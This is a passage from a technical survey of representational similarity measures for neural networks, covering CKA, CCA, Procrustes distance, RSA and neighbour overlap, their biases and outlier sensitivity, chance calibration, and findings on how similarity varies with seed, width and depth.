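Here Q is a rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Before scaling, XᵀY has singular values 12 and 12, and the squared entries of X and of Y each sum to 40. After scaling, the singular values sum to 24/40 = 0.6, so the distance between X and Y is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The distance between X and Z is 0 because a reflection swaps the two features. If one layer has fewer features, padding its matrix with columns of zeros makes the sizes match.

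This convention, from Ding, Denain and Steinhardt's *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), gives distances from 0 to 2. Other papers take the square root, which is 0.89 here, or the angle whose cosine is 0.6, about 53 degrees. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) points out that the angle doesn't depend on the overall scale of the features, but the plain distance does unless one scales them first. Procrustes distances from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same convention.

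Procrustes distance uses the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA uses the sum of their squares, so Procrustes distance depends less on the strongest directions. For the two layers that share one direction out of ten, the sum of the singular values after scaling is 100/190, or 0.53, which is between the CKA of 0.92 and the mean canonical correlation of 0.1.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a family of distances that differ in which changes they allow to the representations before comparing them. The strictest allows only reordering the channels. Another removes differences in variance between directions and then allows rotations, which makes it related to CCA.

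All of these are true metrics, so they satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Scores such as 1 minus a correlation can violate it. If A, B and C are directions in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, 1 minus the cosine is 0.13 from A to B and from B to C, but 0.5 from A to C. The angles between them do satisfy the inequality, since 30 + 30 = 60.

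If a distance measure violates the triangle inequality, two networks could each be close to a third and still be far from each other. This matters to a developer sorting hundreds of candidate networks into groups, but not to an engineer comparing just two detectors. Williams and colleagues found such violations for about 10% of 100,000 pairs of image classifiers when they measured distance as 1 minus a variant of the mean canonical correlation. Using the angle as the distance instead removed the violations.

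They also adapted the distance to convolutional layers. If the feature maps are flattened, a rotation can mix positions as well as channels, so scrambling the positions in the same way for every image doesn't change the distance. Their convolutional version rotates only the channels and keeps each position in place. It also needed fewer images to give a stable value. At 10,000 images it had nearly settled, while the flattened distance was still rising.

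### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour-overlap measures use even less information. For each image, they find the k nearest images in each network and count how many the two lists have in common. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, define the most common version, mutual k-nearest neighbours, as

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

where N_X(i) is the set of the k images nearest to image i in X. With k = 1, X and Z score 1, and X and Y score 0 because every image has a different nearest neighbour. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average. For four images that is 0.33, and for 1,000 images with k = 10 it is about 0.01.

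*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes two variants. One divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different images in the two lists combined, so two lists of 10 that share 5 neighbours score 5/15 instead of 5/10. The other also considers the order of the shared neighbours.

The score ignores every change in distance that leaves the neighbours the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes the loss of overlap as a count of the neighbours that the second network moves across the neighbourhood's boundary. If X's first feature shrinks from ±3 to ±1.1, image 2 is still the nearest to image 1, and the overlap with the original X stays at 1. If it shrinks to ±0.9, image 3 is nearer and the overlap drops to 0. Between ±1.1 and ±0.9, linear CKA with the original X falls only from 0.84 to 0.71.

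*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) notes that CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel gives values close to neighbour overlap, because the kernel is near 0 for all but the closest images. The paper also measures how many of an image's neighbours share its class, which shows how well a layer separates the classes.

Gröger and colleagues found that vision and language models place the same items near one another, but at different distances. A study by You and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale. They connected all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links, then compared the links across models. Many of the links matched, but agreement was much lower when their lengths also had to match.

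### What each measure ignores

The table shows how each change to one network's features affects each score. RSA here uses Euclidean distances and a rank correlation, and Procrustes distance is computed on scaled features. The linear regression score here is the share of variance in one network's features that the other's can predict.

| Measure | Reorder channels | Rotate | Multiply all features by one factor | Stretch some directions |
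|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| SVCCA | Same | Same | Same | Same only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | Same | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Linear regression | Same | Same | Same | Same only for the predicting network |
| Linear CKA | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| RBF CKA | Same | Same | Same if σ follows the median distance | Changes |
| RSA | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
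| Procrustes distance | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Neighbour overlap | Same | Same | Same | Can change |

Kornblith and colleagues argue that rotating the features should not affect the score because, at least in a linear network, it doesn't alter how gradient descent learns from them. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out that whether a score should ignore rotations depends on its purpose. If each axis has a fixed meaning, two representations that differ by a rotation are not equivalent.

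When Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to an AlexNet layer, it removed most of the matches between channels and concepts. Linear CKA, RSA, Procrustes distance and neighbour overlap would still all score the rotated layer as identical to the original. So even a perfect score on these measures doesn't mean that a label for channel 12 in one network applies to any single channel in another. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure that compares the responses of single neurons and also works for layers of different widths.

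### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures. If two networks have the same architecture but different random starts, layer 4 of one should be most similar to layer 4 of the other. They trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched a layer to its counterpart, excluding the final class scores.

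| Measure | Correct layer |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.8 of the median distance | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean of squares | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean | 1.4% |

Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time, so PWCCA did no better than chance. Linear CKA differs from linear HSIC only in dividing by the size of each table, which accounts for the rise from 22.2% to 99.3%.

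CKA's large lead over CCA on these convolutional networks may not carry over to other architectures. The first layer here gives 16,384 values per image and the last pooling layer only 64, so the chance correlations that CCA finds probably differ greatly between layers. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders, which are language networks whose layers all have the same width, using 75,804 word tokens in place of images. Every measure did much better than chance. At one point in each layer, CCA with the mean of squares found the right layer 95.2% of the time, compared with 73.6% for linear CKA.

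Passing the test shows that a measure responds more to a layer's depth than to the random seed, but not that the networks agree closely. The correct match can score only 0.3, as long as all the other layers score 0.2. A measure could also pass without comparing the images. For example, it could identify a layer from the number of directions that hold most of its variance, if that number differed between layers but was stable between seeds.

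A useful measure should also detect changes that affect what a network can do. Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model, by deleting the weakest principal components of its last layer and checking how well a simple classifier could still judge from the remaining features whether a film review was positive. CKA did not show a larger difference between the damaged and original layers than between the same layer in separate training runs until 97% of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance detected the damage when about 85% of the components were gone and accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA detected it at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

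PWCCA had the opposite problem. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model trained with a different seed. But the seed can also affect how a model behaves. Among 100 BERT models that differed only in the seed of their final training stage, accuracy on unusual test sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences in accuracy, and CKA did so least well.

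Ding and colleagues trained 100 small ResNet image classifiers with different seeds and tested them on photographs with added noise, altered contrast and other corruptions. CKA and Procrustes distance, computed on clean images, barely predicted which networks would perform differently on the corrupted ones, with rank correlations of 0.04 and 0.06. Two traffic-sign detectors could therefore score as similar on clear photographs and still respond differently to haze.

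### What a linear readout can decode

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give these scores a more practical meaning. They consider reading a property of each image, such as whether it shows a car, from a weighted sum of a layer's features. They choose the weights so that the sum matches the property as closely as possible, subject to a limit on how large the weights can be. They do this for both networks and measure how well the two readouts agree. This agreement, averaged over all possible properties and normalized, equals linear CKA.

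In the four-image example, let the target be +1 for images 1 and 2 and −1 for images 3 and 4. The best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, where z is the list of targets, so the readout is proportional to XXᵀz. This gives 36z for X and 4z for Y. Both networks separate the images correctly, but the signal from X is nine times as strong. For a target that separates images 1 and 3 from 2 and 4, the strengths are reversed. Multiplying the two networks' strengths for each target and adding the products gives 36 × 4 + 4 × 36 = 288, which is the numerator of the CKA formula. Other independent targets add nothing to this sum.

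If we limit the size of the readout instead of the size of its weights, weak directions are as easy to use as strong ones. Both targets can then be read from X and Y at full strength, and the average agreement is the mean squared canonical correlation, which is 1. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends on whether a property that needs large weights should count as equally available.

Harvey and colleagues also prove that two networks with a small Procrustes distance must have similar readouts on average. The reverse holds only when the difference between the two tables of image pairs lies in a few directions. If the difference is spread over many directions, the readouts can be similar on average even though the Procrustes distance is large, so Procrustes distance is the stricter measure.

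The averaging is a weakness if only a few properties matter. The average covers every way of labelling the images, and the simplest version treats two consecutive frames from the same street as no more likely to share a label than any two others. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead compare the readouts for one chosen target, such as the presence of a pole in the case of the traffic-sign detector. But a readout shows only that the information is available at that layer. An engineer could decode "pole" equally well from two detectors even if only one of them relies on it to find stop signs.

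## When a similarity score misleads

In the four-image example, X and Y agree less than they would on average if their images were paired at random. Linear CKA between them is 0.22, which on its own looks like slight agreement. Reordering the rows of Y changes which image in Y is paired with each image in X, and the average CKA over all 24 possible orders is 0.41.

Nobody would compare real networks on four images, but the same thing happens with thousands of images when the layers are wide enough.

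### High scores for unrelated features

The score misleads because of the diagonal of XXᵀ. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an image with itself, which can't be negative, so the diagonals of two tables agree regardless of what the features respond to.

Take n images and two networks with p random features each, all independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry averages p in both tables, so the n diagonal products add up to about np². The off-diagonal products are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. CKA divides the total by the sizes of the tables. The square of a diagonal entry averages p² + 2p, and that of an off-diagonal entry averages p, so the squared entries of each table add up to about np(p + n + 1). Dividing gives

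CKA ≈ p/(p + n + 1)

The formula gives only 0.01 for 100 features and 10,000 images, but 0.50 for 1,000 of each and 0.91 for 10,000 features and 1,000 images. A later section applies it to YOLOv3.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version for layers of different widths:

CKA ≈ p₁p₂ / √((p₁² + (n + 1)p₁)(p₂² + (n + 1)p₂))

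CKA can rise with the number of columns in a table even when the data are random. In one test, a 1,024×1,024 table of random numbers was compared with other random tables that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to the formula, CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, and the measured score did rise steeply. An engineer comparing one layer with others of different widths could easily mistake a score raised by width for a match.

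Real features vary together, so a layer with 10,000 of them may behave like one with far fewer. The participation ratio estimates this effective number of dimensions from the variances λᵢ of the principal components:

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For X, with variances 9 and 1, D is 100/82 = 1.22. The average CKA over all shuffles is exactly √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1), which for X and Y is 1.22/3 = 0.41. If D is 20 in both layers, this baseline is 0.02 with 1,000 images, however many features the layers have.

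Murphy and colleagues also ran a shuffling test on real data, comparing two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings of brain activity from people viewing the same photographs. Shuffling the recordings should have destroyed any agreement. But CKA fell only slightly with functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and didn't fall at all with magnetoencephalography, which measures magnetic fields.

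The remedy is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal:

1. Compute the table of dot products for each network and set its diagonal to 0.
2. From every other entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2).
3. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the tables, as in ordinary CKA.

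In X, this changes the first row from 10, 8, −8, −10 to 0, 11.33, −4.67, −6.67. Debiased CKA between X and Y is −0.32, and the average over all 24 orders is 0. In the brain data, debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the functional MRI recordings in their correct order, it was slightly positive, and early visual areas matched early layers best, as previous research had found. For magnetoencephalography, it was zero even in the correct order, so the ordinary scores had come entirely from the bias.

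Brain recordings have a second source of bias, because they cover only a sample of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive corrected HSIC estimators for this case in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Someone who can record every channel of a detector, and is interested only in those channels, doesn't need the correction for sampled neurons.

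Even the corrected score is biased. CKA is a ratio, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither it nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They study a distance that has one, HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y). The bound on its variance shrinks with the sum of 1/M, 1/N₁ and 1/N₂, where M is the number of images and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of sampled neurons. With 100 of each, the sum is 0.03. Raising only the images to 10,000 lowers it to about 0.02, while raising all three to 200 lowers it to 0.015. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend using about as many images as neurons. Unlike CKA, their distance changes if all the features of one network are multiplied by the same factor.

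### A few images can decide the score

More images don't protect CKA from outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved a theorem about what happens when some of the images move. Start with a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a set S of the images in place and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

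ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of S‖² / (mean of ‖x‖²) × √D

Here ρ is the share of images in S, and ‖mean of S‖² is the squared length of their average feature vector. The denominator is the average squared length of the feature vectors over all images, and D is the participation ratio of X.

Suppose images 2 and 4 of the example move far away, while 1 and 3 stay. Then ρ is ½, so the first factor is 1. The mean of images 1 and 3 is (0, 1), with squared length 1, and the average squared length is 10. The limit is 1 × 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11. If images 3 and 4 move instead, the mean of the other two is (3, 0) and the limit is 0.99. A large enough shift is much larger than all other variance in the copy, so effectively only the split between moved and unmoved images remains. The first limit is lower because X separates images 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 only along its weak direction, whereas it separates 1 and 2 from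 3 and 4 along its strong one.

A single outlier among 10,000 images makes the first factor 1/9,999. If that image had a vector of average length and D is 10, CKA falls towards 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 images have kept their positions relative to one another. The shift might not change the next layer's output at all, since weights at right angles to its direction cancel it.

Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier's representations of 10,000 images at the last layer before the output, and moved one class away from the others without crossing the planes that separate the classes. The CKA similarity between the original and altered representations quickly dropped to about 0, even though one linear classifier could still classify both with more than 90% accuracy. A single image had to move much further to have a comparable effect.

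They then changed CKA on purpose. Starting from a network with 85.9% accuracy, they continued training it to keep its original outputs while bringing CKA between every pair of layers close to a chosen target. Accuracy was 85.5% when they made all the layers as similar as possible and 85.4% when they made them as dissimilar as possible. They could also make the chart of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin. In one of the altered networks, a group of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest, as in the theorem, though this was not one of the training goals.

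These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues don't argue against using CKA. Their warning applies most to networks whose training nobody has documented or controlled. An outside assessor could not rely on a high CKA score between a manufacturer's old and new detectors if the manufacturer had a reason to train for a high score.

Outliers also occur without manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite work from 2022 that traced high CKA between the late layers of very large networks to a few dominant images. They recommend using several measures and plotting the data. A plot of the first two principal components will often reveal a distant group, and one can then recompute the score without it. Switching to Procrustes distance does not solve the problem, because it rises to 1.37 on its scale from 0 to 2 in the example with images 2 and 4. An RBF kernel with σ at 0.2 of the median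 distance stayed stable when Davari and colleagues moved one of two artificial clusters, because each point kept its close neighbours. But that kernel did much worse than wider ones in Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test.

### Changes in weak directions barely register

CKA works with squared variances, so it is very sensitive to outliers and barely changes when a weak direction disappears. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and twenty with variance 4 each. Deleting the twenty removes 80 of the 180 units of variance, or 44%, but CKA between the original layer and the reduced one is still 100/√(100² + 20 × 4²) = 0.98. The Procrustes distance between them is 0.51.

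This fits the deletion test that Ding and colleagues ran on BERT, where CKA registered the damage much later than Procrustes distance or PWCCA. That test depends on a threshold, so they also measured how well each score tracks accuracy across a collection of representations. Their reference was the representation on which a simple classifier was most accurate. For each of the others, they computed its distance from the reference and how far its accuracy fell below the reference's. The table gives the rank correlation between the two.

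| Network | What varied | Task for the simple classifier | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Seed and layer | Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT | Seed and layer | Is a film review positive? | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT | Seed and deleted components | Is a film review positive? | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-14 | Seed and layer | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
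| ResNet-14 | Seed and layer | House numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |

CKA comes last only where the components vary. PWCCA has no values for ResNet-14 because the layers have more features than there are images. Procrustes distance is never far from the best, which makes it a reasonable default, but it has no advantage over CKA on the image classifier. Ding and colleagues ran the deletion test only on BERT. How much CKA would miss in a convolutional layer depends on whether that layer's weak directions carry useful information. In the detector of British traffic signs, a feature for a rare sign would be a likely example of a weak but useful direction, since it varies little over a typical set of street images.

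### Agreement that comes from the images

Davari and colleagues compared three networks of the same design: one that had learned the true CIFAR-10 labels, one that had memorized random labels, and one that was untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, although their filters looked completely different and were not equally useful. This is probably because all three networks received the same images. Two photographs of a grey road under a blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any early layer will give them similar features.

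In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) correct for this by computing a third table, which holds the similarities between the raw images. They use regression to remove the part of each network's table that this third table predicts, then compare what remains.

Suppose the similarities for six pairs of images are (2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 2) in the pixels, (3, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1) in the first network and (2, 0, −2, −1, −1, 2) in the second. The cosine similarity between the two networks' lists is 12/14 ≈ 0.86. Subtracting the pixel similarities from each network's list leaves (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0, so all of the agreement came from the images.

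The correction can remove too much. If two detectors both recognize stop signs by their red colour, part of that agreement will also be present in the pixels, and the regression will remove it. It is therefore best to report the score both with and without the correction.

A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that networks behave alike, even on the images used to compute it. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared classifiers on ImageNet and split the images by whether the networks' predictions agreed. Measures of overall geometry gave higher similarity scores for the images on which the predictions disagreed.

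Symmetries in the images can have the opposite effect and make equally good networks look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, illustrate this with four ReLU neurons that encode an angle. Each neuron responds most to its preferred angle, and these angles are 90 degrees apart. If they are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an input at 0 degrees gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and one at 90 degrees gives (0, 1, 0, 0), so their dot product is 0. If all the preferred angles shift by 45 degrees, the same inputs give (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), with a dot product of 0.5. A later layer can recover the angle perfectly from either code, but for inputs at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, CKA between the two codes is only 0.82, because no rotation of the features turns one into the other.

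The effect also appeared after training. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct one handwritten character at 180 different rotations. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew, with a correlation of −0.91, while the offset had no clear effect on reconstruction error.

In the simple model, the effect fades as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron responds to half of all angles, the dot product varies by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by 0.025 with sixteen. The effect fades less when each neuron responds to a narrower range of angles, and training can leave only a few neurons active. Three pretrained image models, including ResNet-18, also gave different similarity tables depending on the starting angle of a series of rotated images. Those differences may not be harmless, since the models may process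 upright and upside-down objects differently. Cars on a road are nearly always upright, so the exact result doesn't carry over to street detectors. Cui and colleagues' correction can't in general remove the effect, and a measure unaffected by it would need the symmetry to be specified in advance.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This favours deep networks, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, even when the layers are unrelated. Suppose the scores of unrelated layers average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 pairs will be about 0.35 and the best of 10,000 about 0.38. Scores from neighbouring layers are not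 independent, so the best score rises more slowly than this, but it still rises.

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring what chance produces. For a single pair of layers, the steps are:

1. Compute the score s for the images in their correct order.
2. Shuffle the order of the images in one network and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in ascending order. For a 5% significance level, the critical value τ is the 191st.
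4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1 and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
5. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

If s is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.50 = 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1 as long as τ is below 1. The four-image example fails this test because one in six orderings of Z's rows gives a CKA of 1 with X, so the perfect match between X and Z has a p-value of about 0.17.

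Calibrating the best score among many layer pairs involves shuffling the images in the same way in all layers of the second network, computing the score for every pair, and keeping the highest. Repeating this with 200 different shuffles gives 200 highest scores, which replace the 200 shuffled scores in step 3. The shuffle has to be the same in every layer to preserve the relationships between the second network's layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best doesn't work, because choosing the best pair still inflates the result.

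Gröger et al. tested the method on random data with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 features. The raw scores rose with the ratio of features to samples, while the calibrated scores stayed at 0. For CKA, calibration gave nearly the same results as the debiased estimator, but it works for any measure, including Procrustes distance, which has a similar bias. Applying it to published comparisons reopened a debate about whether networks become more alike as they get larger (see the next section). You et al. caution that a rising score shows convergence only in the aspects of geometry that the measure compares.

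The method assumes that the images are interchangeable. Consecutive frames of a dashboard video are not, so an engineer would have to keep related frames together when shuffling. Passing the test also shows little, because two detectors that agree only on the brightness of the scene would score above chance. Xiong and colleagues object that a baseline from resampling doesn't remove the bias from sampling too few images or neurons. Gröger and colleagues reply in effect that calibration also corrects the inflation when two networks do share a signal. They show this mathematically and on real networks at a fixed number of images.

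### Choosing a measure

Each of these faults affects some measures more than others, so researchers need to know which ones work best in practice. The *ReSi* benchmark compares 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. It has six tests:

- **Accuracy:** among ten networks that differ only in their seed, do less similar pairs differ more in accuracy?
- **Output:** do less similar pairs also differ more in their predictions for each input?
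- **Random labels:** can the measure separate networks by how many of their training labels were random?
- **Shortcuts:** can it separate networks by how reliably an artificial mark in the training data gave away the label?
- **Augmentation:** can it separate networks by how strongly the training inputs were altered?
- **Layers:** within one network, does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

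The table shows the results for ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The accuracy, output and layer columns are rank correlations. In the other three columns, 1 means perfect separation. This variant of neighbour overlap divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct images in the two lists combined.

| Measure | Accuracy | Output | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layers |
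|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Neighbour overlap | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Linear regression | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

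No measure is best everywhere. Over all tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. For vision, *ReSi* recommends neighbour overlap, which ranks best overall, yet CKA does at least as well on five of the six tests in this table. The ranking depends on which networks and datasets are included, so it makes more sense to choose a measure by how well it does on the test closest to the question.

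For the traffic-sign detectors, that is the shortcut test, because a pole beneath every stop sign is a shortcut too. Nearly all the measures in the table separated the groups almost perfectly. However, *ReSi* computed the features on test images whose marks were random and so no longer matched the labels. The developers would likewise need images of poles without signs and signs without poles. The result may also not hold for other networks, since no measure scored above 0.64 on BERT in this test. *ReSi* covers only classifiers and, except in the layer test, only their last hidden layer, so it doesn't show how well the measures would work on a detector's backbone or neck.

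The accuracy and output correlations are low throughout, and some newer measures aim to raise them. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) rescale a centred similarity table so that each row contains the probabilities of stepping from one image to any other in a random walk. Raising this table to a power gives the probabilities after several steps, which reflect coarser structure in the data. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives one table, so a single score can compare whole networks instead of pairs of layers.

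On Ding and colleagues' hardest language tests, where networks differ in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the multi-layer version of CKA raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 on one and from 0.12 to 0.20 on the other. In the accuracy test on *ReSi*'s image classifiers, the several-step version of CKA scored 0.38 on ResNet18, compared with 0.36 for ordinary CKA. On VGG11, a multi-layer version of distance correlation, a relative of CKA, scored 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best earlier measure. Each of these *ReSi* correlations comes from only 45 pairs of ten networks, so a difference of 0.02 is no evidence that one measure is better, and a difference of 0.08 is only weak evidence. Khandait and Gerken also found that the best choice of layers for language models differed between the accuracy and output tests. Picking the layers after seeing the results inflates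 the score, as does taking the best of many layer pairs.

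## How similarity changes with seed, width, architecture and training data

Most measurements of agreement come from image classifiers, which take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times with one setting changed. Several of the best-known results use scores that are not corrected for chance agreement. The missing correction matters a great deal for some of these results and hardly at all for others.

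### Runs that differ only in the seed

Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations to find which directions two runs share. A principal component of network A is a list with one value per image. Multiplying this list by XXᵀ, the table of dot products between the images' activations in A, scales the list without changing its direction. If network B has the same component with the same variance, multiplying by B's table scales the list by the same amount.

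In the trained networks, the two tables were similar in their largest components and differed in the rest. The last layer before the class scores has 64 features, but the networks shared only about ten dimensions there, the same as the number of classes. Kornblith and colleagues did not correct for chance similarity, but it adds little in such a narrow layer. With 10,000 images, two sets of 64 unrelated features have a CKA below 0.01.

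Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed even less between runs, varying only the starting weights. They trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer convolutional classifier, on the same CIFAR-10 images in the same order. Accuracy ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%. For each network, they listed the distances between all pairs of 1,000 test images, as in RSA. They scored similarity as the squared correlation between two networks' lists, which is the share of variance the lists have in common.

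The lists agreed closely in the first layer and less in later ones, sharing 44% of their variance in the last layer. Changing only the starting weights reduced agreement about as much as training on entirely separate images of the same classes. In a second design, agreement fell only to 71%. Among ten AlexNets trained on ImageNet, agreement fell to 62% in the first fully connected layer but was 84% in the layer before the output.

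The networks differed mostly within classes. When Mehrer and colleagues replaced the images of each class with their average feature vector, the shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C rose from 44% to 88%. So two networks may both place trucks near cars and far from frogs, but differ in which trucks they place close together. Training rewards a classifier for separating the classes, not for arranging the trucks in any particular way. This fits the ten shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found. Ten class averages can differ in at most nine directions, and a trained classifier probably spreads its images out most along those.

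The 44% also depends on the choice of distance. Mehrer and colleagues used 1 minus the correlation between two feature vectors, but with Euclidean distance the figure is 74%. Euclidean distance also reflects how strongly each image activates the layer overall, which they think can hide finer differences. They did not correct these scores for chance either, but chance agreement would only raise them, so it can't explain why they are low.

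The networks agreed most after the first pass through the training images, and agreement fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.91. But among Morcos and colleagues' networks of different widths, the more accurate ones were more alike. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks agree.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the channels at each training step, raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 65% at the best setting. Considerable differences remained, so Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and drawing conclusions only from groups of them. By that standard, an engineer cannot draw general conclusions from labelling the features of one trained detector.

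### Width and depth

Morcos and colleagues found with PWCCA that wider networks agree more, and Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA. The CKA between runs approached 1 as the number of channels increased, and early layers needed fewer channels than later ones to approach 1.

These CKA scores are not corrected for chance agreement, which can rise with width. If the 16,384 values in the first layer of Kornblith and colleagues' standard network were independent, two unrelated layers of that size would have a CKA of 0.62 on 10,000 images, and 0.77 at twice the width. Chance agreement between real features is probably much lower, and Morcos and colleagues found that similarity rises with width even when they compared the same number of channels at every width. The trend is therefore probably real, though these scores may exaggerate it.

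Extra layers can contribute little. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated a network's layers eight times, its accuracy fell, and more than half of the layers had nearly the same representation as the last one. The accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer's features stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets with up to 164 layers, or up to ten times the standard width, on CIFAR-10, with ten seeds for each design. They computed CKA over small batches of images with an unbiased estimator, so chance agreement does not inflate the scores.

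In the larger networks, a long run of consecutive layers had almost identical representations, which Nguyen and colleagues call block structure. It depends on the size of the network relative to its training set, since narrower networks also developed a block when trained on fewer images. Some of the layers in a block seem redundant, because removing several from the middle of a network hardly affected its accuracy.

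Small networks trained from different seeds were similar layer by layer. In large networks, layers outside the block were somewhat similar across seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. When networks of different widths and depths had no block, each layer in one corresponded roughly to the layer at the same relative depth in the other. For example, a layer halfway through a 32-layer network would match one about halfway through a 56-layer network.

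Inside a block, a single principal component accounts for most of the variance, and CKA depends almost entirely on that component. This could explain why the results for large networks seem to contradict the finding that wider networks agree more. Suppose two layers share ten directions with variance 1, and each layer also has one direction with variance 90 that is unrelated to the other layer. Their CKA is 10/(90² + 10) ≈ 0.001, even though ten of the eleven directions match perfectly, and it would be 1 without the unrelated directions.

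Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the large component to a small group of images. These images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another run with a different seed. Some of the images' values along the component were orders of magnitude above the median.

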